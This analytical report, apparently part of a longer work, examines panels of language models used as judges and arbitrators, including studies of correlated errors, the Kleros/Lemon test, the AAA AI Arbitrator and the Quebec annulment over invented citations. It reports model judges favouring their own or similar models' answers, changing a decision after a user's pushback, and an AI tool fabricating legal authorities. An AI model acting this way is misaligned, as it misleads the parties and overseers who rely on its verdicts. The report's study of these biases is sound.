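In arbitration, a party worried about one arbitrator's leanings can hope the other two will outvote that arbitrator. In their article for Wolters Kluwer, Ast, George and Dean of the dispute platform Kleros suggest using panels of models in the same way. Models cost far less than arbitrators, so a panel could have dozens of members. They compare such panels to the popular courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case, and ask whether large panels would make challenges unnecessary.

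Model evaluation has had its own version of the arbitration panel since *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed replacing one large judge model with several smaller ones from different families.

The members of a three-person tribunal discuss the case with each other, and where each side has appointed one of them, any loyalty those two feel to their appointers favors opposite sides. The models on a panel usually vote separately, and often one deployer has chosen them all. Whether such a panel removes bias depends on how similar its members' biases are.

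### What averaging removes

Averaging works well against a bias that only one judge has. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other seven judges did. If the final ranking averages all eight judges, Sol's vote improves its own position by an eighth of that, or 0.37 places. The other judges also favour their own answers. This partly offsets Sol's advantage over them, but not over a candidate that has no judge of its own on the panel.

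Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives polished prose an extra quarter of a point, so does the panel, however many judges it has. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes something like this in a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The jury was consistently stricter than panels of medical experts, and the researchers had to calibrate it against 300 expert scores. The three models agreed so closely that comparing their scores with one another would not have revealed the problem.

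Many errors fall between these extremes. They vary from case to case, but the judges tend to make them on the same cases. Suppose each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The variance of the average of $n$ judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

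With independent judges, the bracket would equal 1. The effective panel size is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, the effective number of independent judges is $n_{\text{eff}} = 9/(1+8\times0.44) = 9/4.52$, or about 2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2.27 here. With a hundred such judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be 2.24.

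### Nine judges worth two

The correlation of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on four tasks of 1,000 items each. Two tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a third was to choose the better explanation of a situation. Each item in these three tasks had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The fourth task, RewardBench, was to choose the better of two responses, and it comes with fixed answers.

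Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges and applied the formula above. Kohli then used a simulation to estimate how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

| Task | Effective panel size | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
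|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, since a deployer can't tell which judge is best without knowing the right answers. A panel at least protects against picking a bad judge, and on the first task it beat its weakest member by more than seven points.

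The shortfall against independent voting is harder to excuse, and it makes unanimity much less reassuring. On the first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

Some of these "errors" are minority opinions. On 51 items, every judge missed the majority answer, and 36 of those were in the third of items that people disagreed about most. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective size was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

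Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. On Kohli's first task, two judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. The IBA's Orange List requires two arbitrators who share an employer to disclose it. A similar rule for models from the same company would miss most of the dependence Kohli measured.

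However, Kohli measured mistakes in general, not favouritism towards a party. Two judges could misread the same difficult sentences and still each prefer their own developer's products. A panel with an effective size of two may therefore dilute self-preference quite well, as the medical example suggests, but do little about shared misunderstandings or tastes.

### Stronger and larger panels

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that stronger judges are less independent, even though they make fewer mistakes. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Across six leading models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs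 of Gemini models.

Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. If a reference answer is wrong and three good judges all reject it, their rejections count as three shared errors, which matters more when the judges make few errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of all labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they used a panel of weaker models, which made many more real mistakes.

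Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent. The errors of the six leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models. All eleven together were worth 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.88 for the six leading models alone. But on RewardBench, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Extra independence helps only if the added judges are accurate enough, and the accuracy they need depends on the task.

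Much larger panels do no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 models on the same three language tasks as Kohli and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The best panel of five or seven was never just the most accurate judges, because those judges largely duplicated each other. Replacing one or two of them with judges ranked 15th or lower made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A deployer needs human labels to find such swaps.

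Asking the same model several times also does not make a panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts of Qwen3 models on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. This is a problem for proposals to use dozens of models, because there are not dozens of developers with strong models. The remaining seats would have to go to related models from the same developers, older versions or repeated runs of the same model.

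### Judges that share a candidate's mistakes

A panel may still favour a candidate even if it excludes models from the candidate's developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do, whoever built them.

They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions in two forms. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, without seeing the correct ones. The measure of similarity is

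$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, calculated from the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy. Without correcting for chance agreement, any two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

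This may reflect shared errors more than favouritism, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct whoever wrote it. The candidate benefits either way. If most of the panel shares the error, a candidate that makes it too wins the vote, while one that answers correctly loses marks.

The problem may also be growing as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They warn that this could undermine model juries. The models they tested are now old, but the high correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 fits the same trend.

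### Other ways of combining votes

A deployer can take the median of three scores instead of the average, so that one partial judge can't raise the result above the higher of the other two scores. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median, but if a judge comes from the candidate's own developer, it removes that judge and averages the other two scores. The median fails when two of the three judges share a bias, because it then discards the fair judge's score as the outlier.

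*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) graded answers to law exams by taking the lowest of three scores, from GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. A judge that is generous to its own model family then can't raise that family's score. But one unduly harsh judge can lower the score of any answer, and the method has no equivalent in a dispute, where being harsh to one party means being generous to the other.

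Statistical methods can improve on majority voting by modelling the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting is not the best rule when judges' errors depend on each other. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate an answer's quality from shared influences on its score, such as length, without using known correct answers. This reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks.

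Other results are less encouraging. The most reliable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A method that weighted judges by their correlations closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on the explanations task. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the median score of models from different developers did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of ratings. Hossain and colleagues also found no rule that was always best, and recommend choosing one by testing the options on about 100 examples with trusted answers.

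Effective panel size is an unreliable guide to that choice. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with a strong position bias would fail together. The panel's effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

### Whether panels could replace challenges

Ast and colleagues ask whether the law of large numbers could replace challenge procedures. There is a good case that it could partly replace them. A challenge only helps a party that knows about a tie and can afford to object, whereas a panel dilutes the effect of ties that nobody has discovered, including a candidate's hidden training on one judge's answers. A panel is also harder to capture, because a company that wants a favourable decision would have to find several models that favour it. If the panel is drawn by lot for each case, the company can't name a favourite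 in its contract.

But by the law of large numbers, a larger panel more predictably reflects its members' average opinion, which may itself be biased. Suppose that in evenly balanced cases every model sides with the company 60% of the time, and that the models' votes are otherwise independent. A panel of nine deciding by majority would then favour the company in 73% of these cases, and a panel of 101 in about 98%.

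The models on a panel could plausibly share a bias. In the hiring experiment by Xu and colleagues, the major models all preferred machine-written résumés to human-written ones, so a panel of them would probably have the same preference. Every member could then be biased against a person who wrote their own submissions, and removing any one member would make little difference.

Whoever picks the panel keeps much of the power of picking a single judge. In the four-family experiment, Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. ChatGPT found for the customer in three of the Lemon complaints and Claude in fourteen, so a company could fill most of its panel with models that decide like ChatGPT. Drawing members by lot gives this power to whoever maintains the pool. Strong models come from a handful of developers, whereas the Athenian courts had thousands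 of citizens to draw from.

Panels could still make some challenges unnecessary. If a panel of nine models votes eight to one and one of the models has a tie to a party, the deployer can discard that model's vote without changing the result. This is easier to defend than relying on the other arbitrators' votes in *Vento v Mexico*, because models that vote separately can't have influenced each other's votes.

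A party that objects to the whole panel needs evidence from outside it, such as the expert scores that showed that the medical jury was strict. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to fact-checking. It identifies when judges are likely to be wrong together and sends the claims they accept to be checked against sources. A party that suspects the judges share a bias would need a way to demand a similar check, even if the panel were larger.

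## Language models in real disputes: a field test, a commercial service and court rulings

Lemon sends some customers' complaints against it about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, where a randomly selected panel of crowdsourced jurors decides them. For their Wolters Kluwer article, Ast, George and Dean had language models decide 99 complaints that jurors had already decided, using the same rules.

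Chance is unlikely to explain why Claude Opus 4.7 decided for the customer in 14 cases and ChatGPT 5.5 in three, though Ast and colleagues don't report whether those cases overlapped. If Claude also found for all three customers who won with ChatGPT, the models disagreed on 11 cases, and Claude sided with the customer in all of them. Two models with the same overall leaning would produce a split at least that lopsided about 0.1% of the time. If there was no overlap, the models disagreed on 17 cases and Claude sided with the customer in 14, which gives a probability of about 1.3%.

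Ast and colleagues report that Claude's total was closer to the human jurors' total. This doesn't show that Claude is the better judge, because nobody has established the right answers and crowdsourced jurors may have their own leanings.

### What changed with a new version

Ast and colleagues then gave the same 99 cases to Claude Opus 4.8, the next version. It reached the same result as Opus 4.7 in 88 of them. Ten of the other 11 decisions switched from the customer to Lemon and one switched from Lemon to the customer, which raised Lemon's win rate from 86% to 95%.

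Eleven changes in 99 cases could easily be noise, since *Pinned and Still Unstable* found comparable rates of change between repeated runs of a single model version. The direction of the changes is harder to dismiss. If the two versions had the same leaning, each change would be equally likely to help either side, and the probability of a split as uneven as ten to one would be

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{11}{0}+\binom{11}{1}}{2^{11}} = 2\times\frac{1+11}{2048} \approx 0.012$$

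The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the customers' favour. On average, two versions with the same leaning would find for the same number of customers, so changes in Lemon's favour would balance changes in the customers' favour, even though Lemon wins most of the cases.

The calculation treats the 11 changes as independent, which they may not be. Many complaints to a cryptocurrency exchange resemble one another, and a single shift in the model's behavior could account for all ten cases that Lemon gained. The result is therefore decent evidence that this update helped Lemon on this kind of complaint, but poor evidence about other companies or updates.

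Ast and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the changed cases and found that Opus 4.8 was stricter about the burden of proof, which decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication records linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong initial case of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that the money had gone to a legitimate payment processor, which fitted a data breach at another company better than a failure by Lemon.

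### Why a leaning is not yet partiality

A strict view of the burden of proof is a legal opinion, and lawyers can disagree about it without being biased. The IBA's Green List includes published general opinions on legal issues. Opus 4.8 also seems to have applied its stricter approach to both sides, since Ast and colleagues attribute the one change in a customer's favour to the same logic. But that is only one case, and the reasons a model gives are not always what produced its verdict.

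The new version also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour. This looks less neutral, because many legal systems interpret unclear terms in a consumer contract against the company that wrote them. It could be a mistake about the law or a tendency to side with companies.

Reversing the roles would help to tell these apart. Suppose Lemon were claiming money from its customers on equally thin evidence. A model that is strict about proof should find for the customers, while one that favours companies would still find for Lemon. Replacing Lemon's name with that of an invented company would show whether the name affects the model's decision.

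The distinction may not matter much to the customers. They nearly always make the claim, and the company holds the login records that could prove it. A rule that is neutral between claimants and respondents can therefore favour the company in almost every case.

Ast and colleagues propose four remedies: lists of approved models with known characteristics, a record of which model and version decided each case, procedures for challenging a model, and panels of several models. Their challenge procedure would go beyond what arbitration now allows. A party could object to a model whose "known disposition" gives reasonable grounds to suspect an imbalance, even if the model had no tie to anyone. In human arbitration, parties deal with an arbitrator's known disposition mainly by choosing someone else, but a customer who has accepted a standard contract can't do that.

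Ast founded Kleros and runs it, George directs its research and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Lemon uses their platform, and the article's preferred remedy, a large panel chosen at random, closely resembles what Kleros already offers. They have published the data, so others can check the counts, and their interest in Kleros is therefore a better reason for caution about the remedies than about the counts.

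### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, offers a commercial service in which an AI system drafts the award. The AAA announced the service in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025); the ICDR is the AAA's international division. The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without a hearing. Both parties must opt in, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

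The parties upload their documents, and the system writes a summary of the case for them to check and correct. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, then confirms the structure of the award. The system evaluates the claims and drafts the award. The arbitrator, who legally makes the decision, revises the draft if necessary and issues the award.

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. The AAA says it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The system also uses a library of legal prompts and "conversational AI". In its two announcements, the AAA doesn't name the underlying language model or its developer, or explain whether "trained" means that it changed the model itself or that it used the old awards to write and test instructions.

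The missing name could matter even in a dispute over a builder's invoice, because AI developers are commissioning a great many data centres. A contractor in a dispute with one of them would want to know whether that developer's model was drafting the award. A similar question could arise if one of the parties were a McKinsey client. The training data may matter too. If past arbitrators tended to favour contractors over owners, or the reverse, a system that imitates their awards would probably do the same.

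In slides for UNCITRAL, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), the AAA's technology chief, Diana Didia, described how the AAA tests the system. Before the launch, the AAA compared the system's results with completed cases. Since then it has monitored the changes human arbitrators make, and its benchmark is parity with humans rather than perfection. Comparison with completed cases is a sensible test of competence, but it would not reveal a bias that the earlier arbitrators shared. An overall accuracy figure could also hide errors that mostly hurt one side.

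The main safeguard is review by the human arbitrator, and its strength depends on how much work the arbitrator does. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how arbitrators can check the system's output effectively and still save the time that is the reason for using it. An arbitrator who reads every document and reasons through the case independently will save little time, but one who only checks that the draft makes sense may miss a slant in which facts it includes. A low rate of corrections would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators deferred to them.

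As of March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). One reason was that both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA has claimed cost savings of 35% to 45%, and told Bloomberg that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). With no awards by March, these figures were forecasts. At the end of May the service was still limited to a narrow set of cases, according to KJK's *AAA ICDR® Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026), although the AAA planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute later in the year.

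The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's documents. Quinn Emanuel describes it as a low-stakes way for sceptical parties to try the technology. A company could also run dozens of its typical disputes through the simulator before deciding whether to put the AI Arbitrator in its contracts. A customer or small subcontractor with a single dispute would learn much less.

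### What surveys of practitioners can show

Since both parties must opt in, the service depends on trust. In September 2026 the AAA and Jus Mundi, a legal-research company, published a survey of arbitration professionals, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*. Respondents who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not.

The comparison can't show whether using AI makes people trust it, as the title implies, or whether people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Following the same people over time would help to separate the two explanations. Both sponsors sell AI products for arbitration, so they benefit from the title's explanation.

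The law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, which don't sell an AI arbitrator, received 2,402 responses to a survey of people involved in arbitration. Legal Futures reports that nine in ten arbitrators and lawyers expected to use AI for research, data analysis and document review, and that errors and bias were among the main obstacles. Expecting to use AI for these tasks doesn't mean they would let it draft the decision.

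Surveys like these help predict whether lawyers will recommend such a service to their clients, but they can't show whether the service is impartial. The respondents are professionals who work in arbitration regularly, so they are unlikely to include someone like the Lemon customer with the $60 charge.

### An award with invented authorities

On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that an AI tool had invented. In *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, the law firm Mayer Brown describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

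A provider of residential care claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The authority replied that the provider had missed a 90-day deadline in their agreement. After a half-day hearing, the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed and dismissed the claim without considering its merits. His award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The only other authorities he cited to support his legal analysis were ones the parties had put forward, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*.

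The court refused to reconsider the merits, including whether the 90-day deadline was valid. It relied on a rule that allows annulment when an arbitration has not followed the procedure the parties agreed to. The parties had chosen a particular person to decide their dispute and were entitled to that person's own reasoning. The court concluded from the invented sources that the arbitrator had probably delegated part of the decision, and it did not require expert evidence that he had used AI.

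Jeanniot gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review. He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the tool may have had no influence on the result, and "delegation" is a strong word for what happened. But the court also found that a party could reasonably think Jeanniot might have reconsidered his position if he had looked up the cases and found they did not exist, and that part of its reasoning would still hold. It resembles the appearance test for bias.

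The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It compared AI tools to law clerks, who may assist as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning, and it said that an award could survive minor or peripheral errors. Its ruling may influence courts elsewhere, because the Quebec rule closely resembles provisions of the New York Convention and the UNCITRAL Model Law, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains. American courts may be less willing to follow it. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would justify overturning an award under US federal law.

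### A claim that no court examined

An earlier American case raised the delegation question but ended without an answer. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games on Steam, claimed that the platform's owner, Valve, had caused him to overpay. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, combined LaPaglia's claim with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside, alleging in part that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

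The evidence was circumstantial. According to the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's commentary *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia pointed to facts in the award that nobody had put in evidence, such as statements about the game platform Roblox. Saydah had issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, and had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past. LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that AI had probably written the award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) cites this reliance as one reason to find the claim "iffy". A language model's guess about who wrote a text is weak evidence, unlike a citation to a nonexistent case, which anyone can check.

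The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The fact that a case involves arbitration does not by itself allow a federal court to hear it. LaPaglia's request raised no question of federal law, and he had not shown that more than $75,000 was at stake, since he had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award. The federal court never considered whether Saydah had used AI, so the case is not a precedent for or against an arbitrator doing so.

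In both LaPaglia's allegation about AI and the Quebec ruling, the complaint was that the chosen human had not done the work, or had done it unreliably, rather than that there was a conflict of interest. It would have been just as strong if the AI tool had been perfectly neutral. Nobody alleged that the tool's developer had a connection with Valve or the health authority. The Quebec court mentioned hidden bias among the general risks of AI, but it annulled the award because of the invented authorities.

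The delegation argument is also much weaker when the parties have agreed to let a model decide. Arbitration Matters points out that very few grounds for annulment may then remain. Such an agreement may not be possible everywhere, since Mayer Brown notes that French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. Where it is possible, a losing party would need some objection other than the use of a machine, and a tie between the model and the opposing party is an obvious one.

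### How far a good advocate can sway a model

A model with no ties to either party can still decide for whichever side argues better. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then read the facts and one argument for each side and chose a winner.

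Each advocate argued for both sides of every case. If arguments had no effect, any two advocates would therefore win about equally often against each other. For two advocates that win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, the judge's persuadability is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

This is how far the better advocate's win rate rises above 50%. If it wins 75% of the contests, $p_2$ is 0.25.

All twenty judges were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge, averaged over all pairs of advocates. The table shows the results for five judges when the gap between the advocates was widest. For contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, it also shows how often the winner changed when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

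| Judge | Stronger advocate's highest win rate | Winner changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

When the order of the arguments was reversed, GPT-5-nano's decisions changed about as often as coin tosses would, so it probably could not tell the better argument from the worse one. Yet judged by win rates alone, it looks like the most independent judge. A useful judge should be open to good arguments and unaffected by their order, and a single measure of persuadability can't test for both.

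A preference for models from the same developer is unlikely to explain much of this. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, which are both OpenAI models, so a general preference for OpenAI's models would not produce it. DeepSeek's judges were also more easily swayed than the GPT-5.1 judge, although none of the advocates was a DeepSeek model.

It is harder to say whether the models responded to good legal reasoning or just to good writing. Suttle and Lillis found that giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case helped it slightly in all eight match-ups they tried, which suggests that legal content matters. They also asked two law graduates to pick the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side. Both graduates, like the model judges, rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the models consistently placed it. The graduates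 agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their choices are not a very reliable standard for assessing the models.

The experiment has no equivalent figure for human judges, who also respond to good advocacy, so it doesn't show that models are easier to sway than people. The effect would be smaller in most disputes, because Suttle and Lillis chose cases that divided experienced judges, and an advocate has less to argue when a breach of contract is clear. The results do show that unequal advocacy can decide a close case.

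Some of the model judges' tendencies would help a party that knew which model was deciding. When one side made more separate arguments than the other, Gemini 3 Pro chose that side only 43% to 45% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3 model chose it 57% to 59% of the time. A lawyer could shorten or lengthen a submission to suit the model. This is more troubling if only the company that chose the model knows which one it is than if both sides know, as they would know a human arbitrator's habits.

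Models can also defer to whoever argues last. In a separate test, models first decided a case without seeing any arguments and then saw an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning allowance, changed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the new argument. It did so 55% of the time when the prompt also included its earlier decision and presented the argument as a user's reply. Any service that invites the parties to comment on a model's draft would need to check for this, because one side may object more persistently than the other.

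Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by the time Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order, so they had to repeat the original trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro to get a fair comparison. A party that wanted to test the model a year after a decision could likewise be unable to rerun the version that decided its case.

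## Sorting a model judge's ties into the conflict tiers

The IBA wrote its conflict tiers for people with law firms, shares and relatives, and the tiers do not mention language models. The placements in the table below are this report's own, and no arbitral body has adopted them.

Each placement starts from the closest entry on the IBA's lists and moves up or down depending on the evidence of bias and on whether the people affected could realistically consent. Evidence of bias alone can't determine the tier, because the duty to disclose also covers ties that merely worry a party. Where no entry fits well, the placement follows the General Standards, because the IBA gives them priority over the lists.

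Several rows treat the developer as the judge's employer and apply General Standard 6(a), under which arbitrators in principle bear their employer's identity. The first digit of each entry number in the second column shows its tier, with 1 for Non-Waivable Red, 2 for Waivable Red, 3 for Orange and 4 for Green.

| Tie | Closest IBA entry | Evidence of bias | Proposed tier | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
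| The judge scores its own output | 1.1, identity with a party | Good on average, but judges vary widely | Non-Waivable Red | A strong judge that prefers its own answer is usually right |
| The judge's developer is a party | 1.1 and 1.2, through General Standard 6(a) | Four of seven developers' models are lenient about their own company's controversies | Non-Waivable Red | The effect is small, and three developers' models don't show it |
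| The judge's developer has a candidate in the comparison | 1.3, through General Standard 6(a) | Several studies find a modest family preference, others none | Waivable Red | Most strong judges have this tie |
| One party tuned the judge or paid for its tuning | 2.1.2, prior involvement; 2.3.6, significant commercial relationship | Indirect | Waivable Red | Tuning may only teach the judge about the trade |
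| The candidate learned from the judge's outputs | 2.3.7, close family relationship | Large for some pairs of models, absent for others | Waivable Red if it imitated complete answers, otherwise Orange | Most new models have read some AI-written text |
| The developer sells services to a party | 2.3.6 or 3.1.7, depending on size | Little direct evidence | Waivable Red if significant, otherwise Orange | Large companies buy from several developers |
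| One party repeatedly selects the judge | 3.1.3, repeat appointments | Versions differ in how often they favour the company | Orange | A model can't hope for another appointment |
| A party rehearses its case before the judge | 3.1.4, mock trials; 2.1.2 | Revising a text to suit a model judge raises its score | Orange if both sides have equal access, otherwise Waivable Red | Preparing a case well is legitimate |
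| Two panel members share a developer | 3.2.1, same employer | Their errors are only slightly more alike than those of other pairs | Orange | Models from different developers share mistakes too |
| The judge learned from general legal writing | 4.1.1, published legal opinions | May create leanings, but not towards a particular party | Green | The writing may favour one side of a recurring dispute |

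### A judge's own work and its developer's products

A deployer loses little by banning a judge from scoring its own output, because the judge's other scores are still usable. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong models are mostly right when they prefer their own answers. But the deployer can find out whether a judge is right only by checking with someone else, and after that check the judge's score of its own output adds little.

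A similar ban should apply when the developer is a party to the dispute. Entry 1.1 bars a party's employees, and a developer has far more control over its model than an employer has over its staff. The ban should include Google, Meta and Alibaba, even though Finke and Casper found no partiality in their models. A developer can change a model's version or instructions while a case is pending, so those findings may not apply to the model the parties are using.

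A tie is harder to classify when the judge's developer has a candidate in the comparison. The developer has a significant financial interest in the outcome, so entry 1.3, read literally, would make the tie non-waivable. However, General Standard 6(a) requires considering the employer's activities in each case, and the evidence for family preference is more mixed than the evidence for self-preference.

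Besides the four-family experiment by Awuni and colleagues, two studies point to a modest effect. Across 7,489 individual verdicts from their child-safety benchmark, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that judges were somewhat less likely to fail a response from their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how safe each model's responses were. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show how much judges favoured the other model from their family.

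Other researchers found no such preference, or the opposite. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared three models' answers to the same questions, after adjusting for the human raters' view of each answer and the view shared by judges from other families. No family significantly preferred its own model, and the largest deviation, 0.035 standard deviations, was against the family's own model. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

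Given these results, a ban that nobody could waive would be excessive, but the developers' consent alone should not be enough to waive it. In a dispute, the parties who accept an arbitrator are also the ones who lose if the arbitrator is biased. In a public ranking, however, the developers could all accept a sibling judge while the buyers who rely on the ranking have no say. The deployer should also need a check by an unconnected judge.

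### Tuning, training and business ties

A party that tunes a judge on documents from the dispute has involved it in the case beforehand. If the party paid the developer a large sum for the work, the two also have a significant commercial relationship. The evidence that this would bias a verdict is indirect, but in experiments by Lehr and colleagues, a single line of instructions reversed GPT-4o's preferences between companies. Tuning can also be useful, for example to teach a judge the vocabulary of shipping contracts, so the other side should be free to accept it. But the other side can't give informed consent without seeing the tuning material.

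No entry on the lists describes a candidate that learned from its judge. The closest match is a close family relationship, because the judge may respond to habits it passed on without recognising anything. The proposed split follows the results on preference leakage. The stricter tier should also include candidates known to have imitated a model that imitated the judge.

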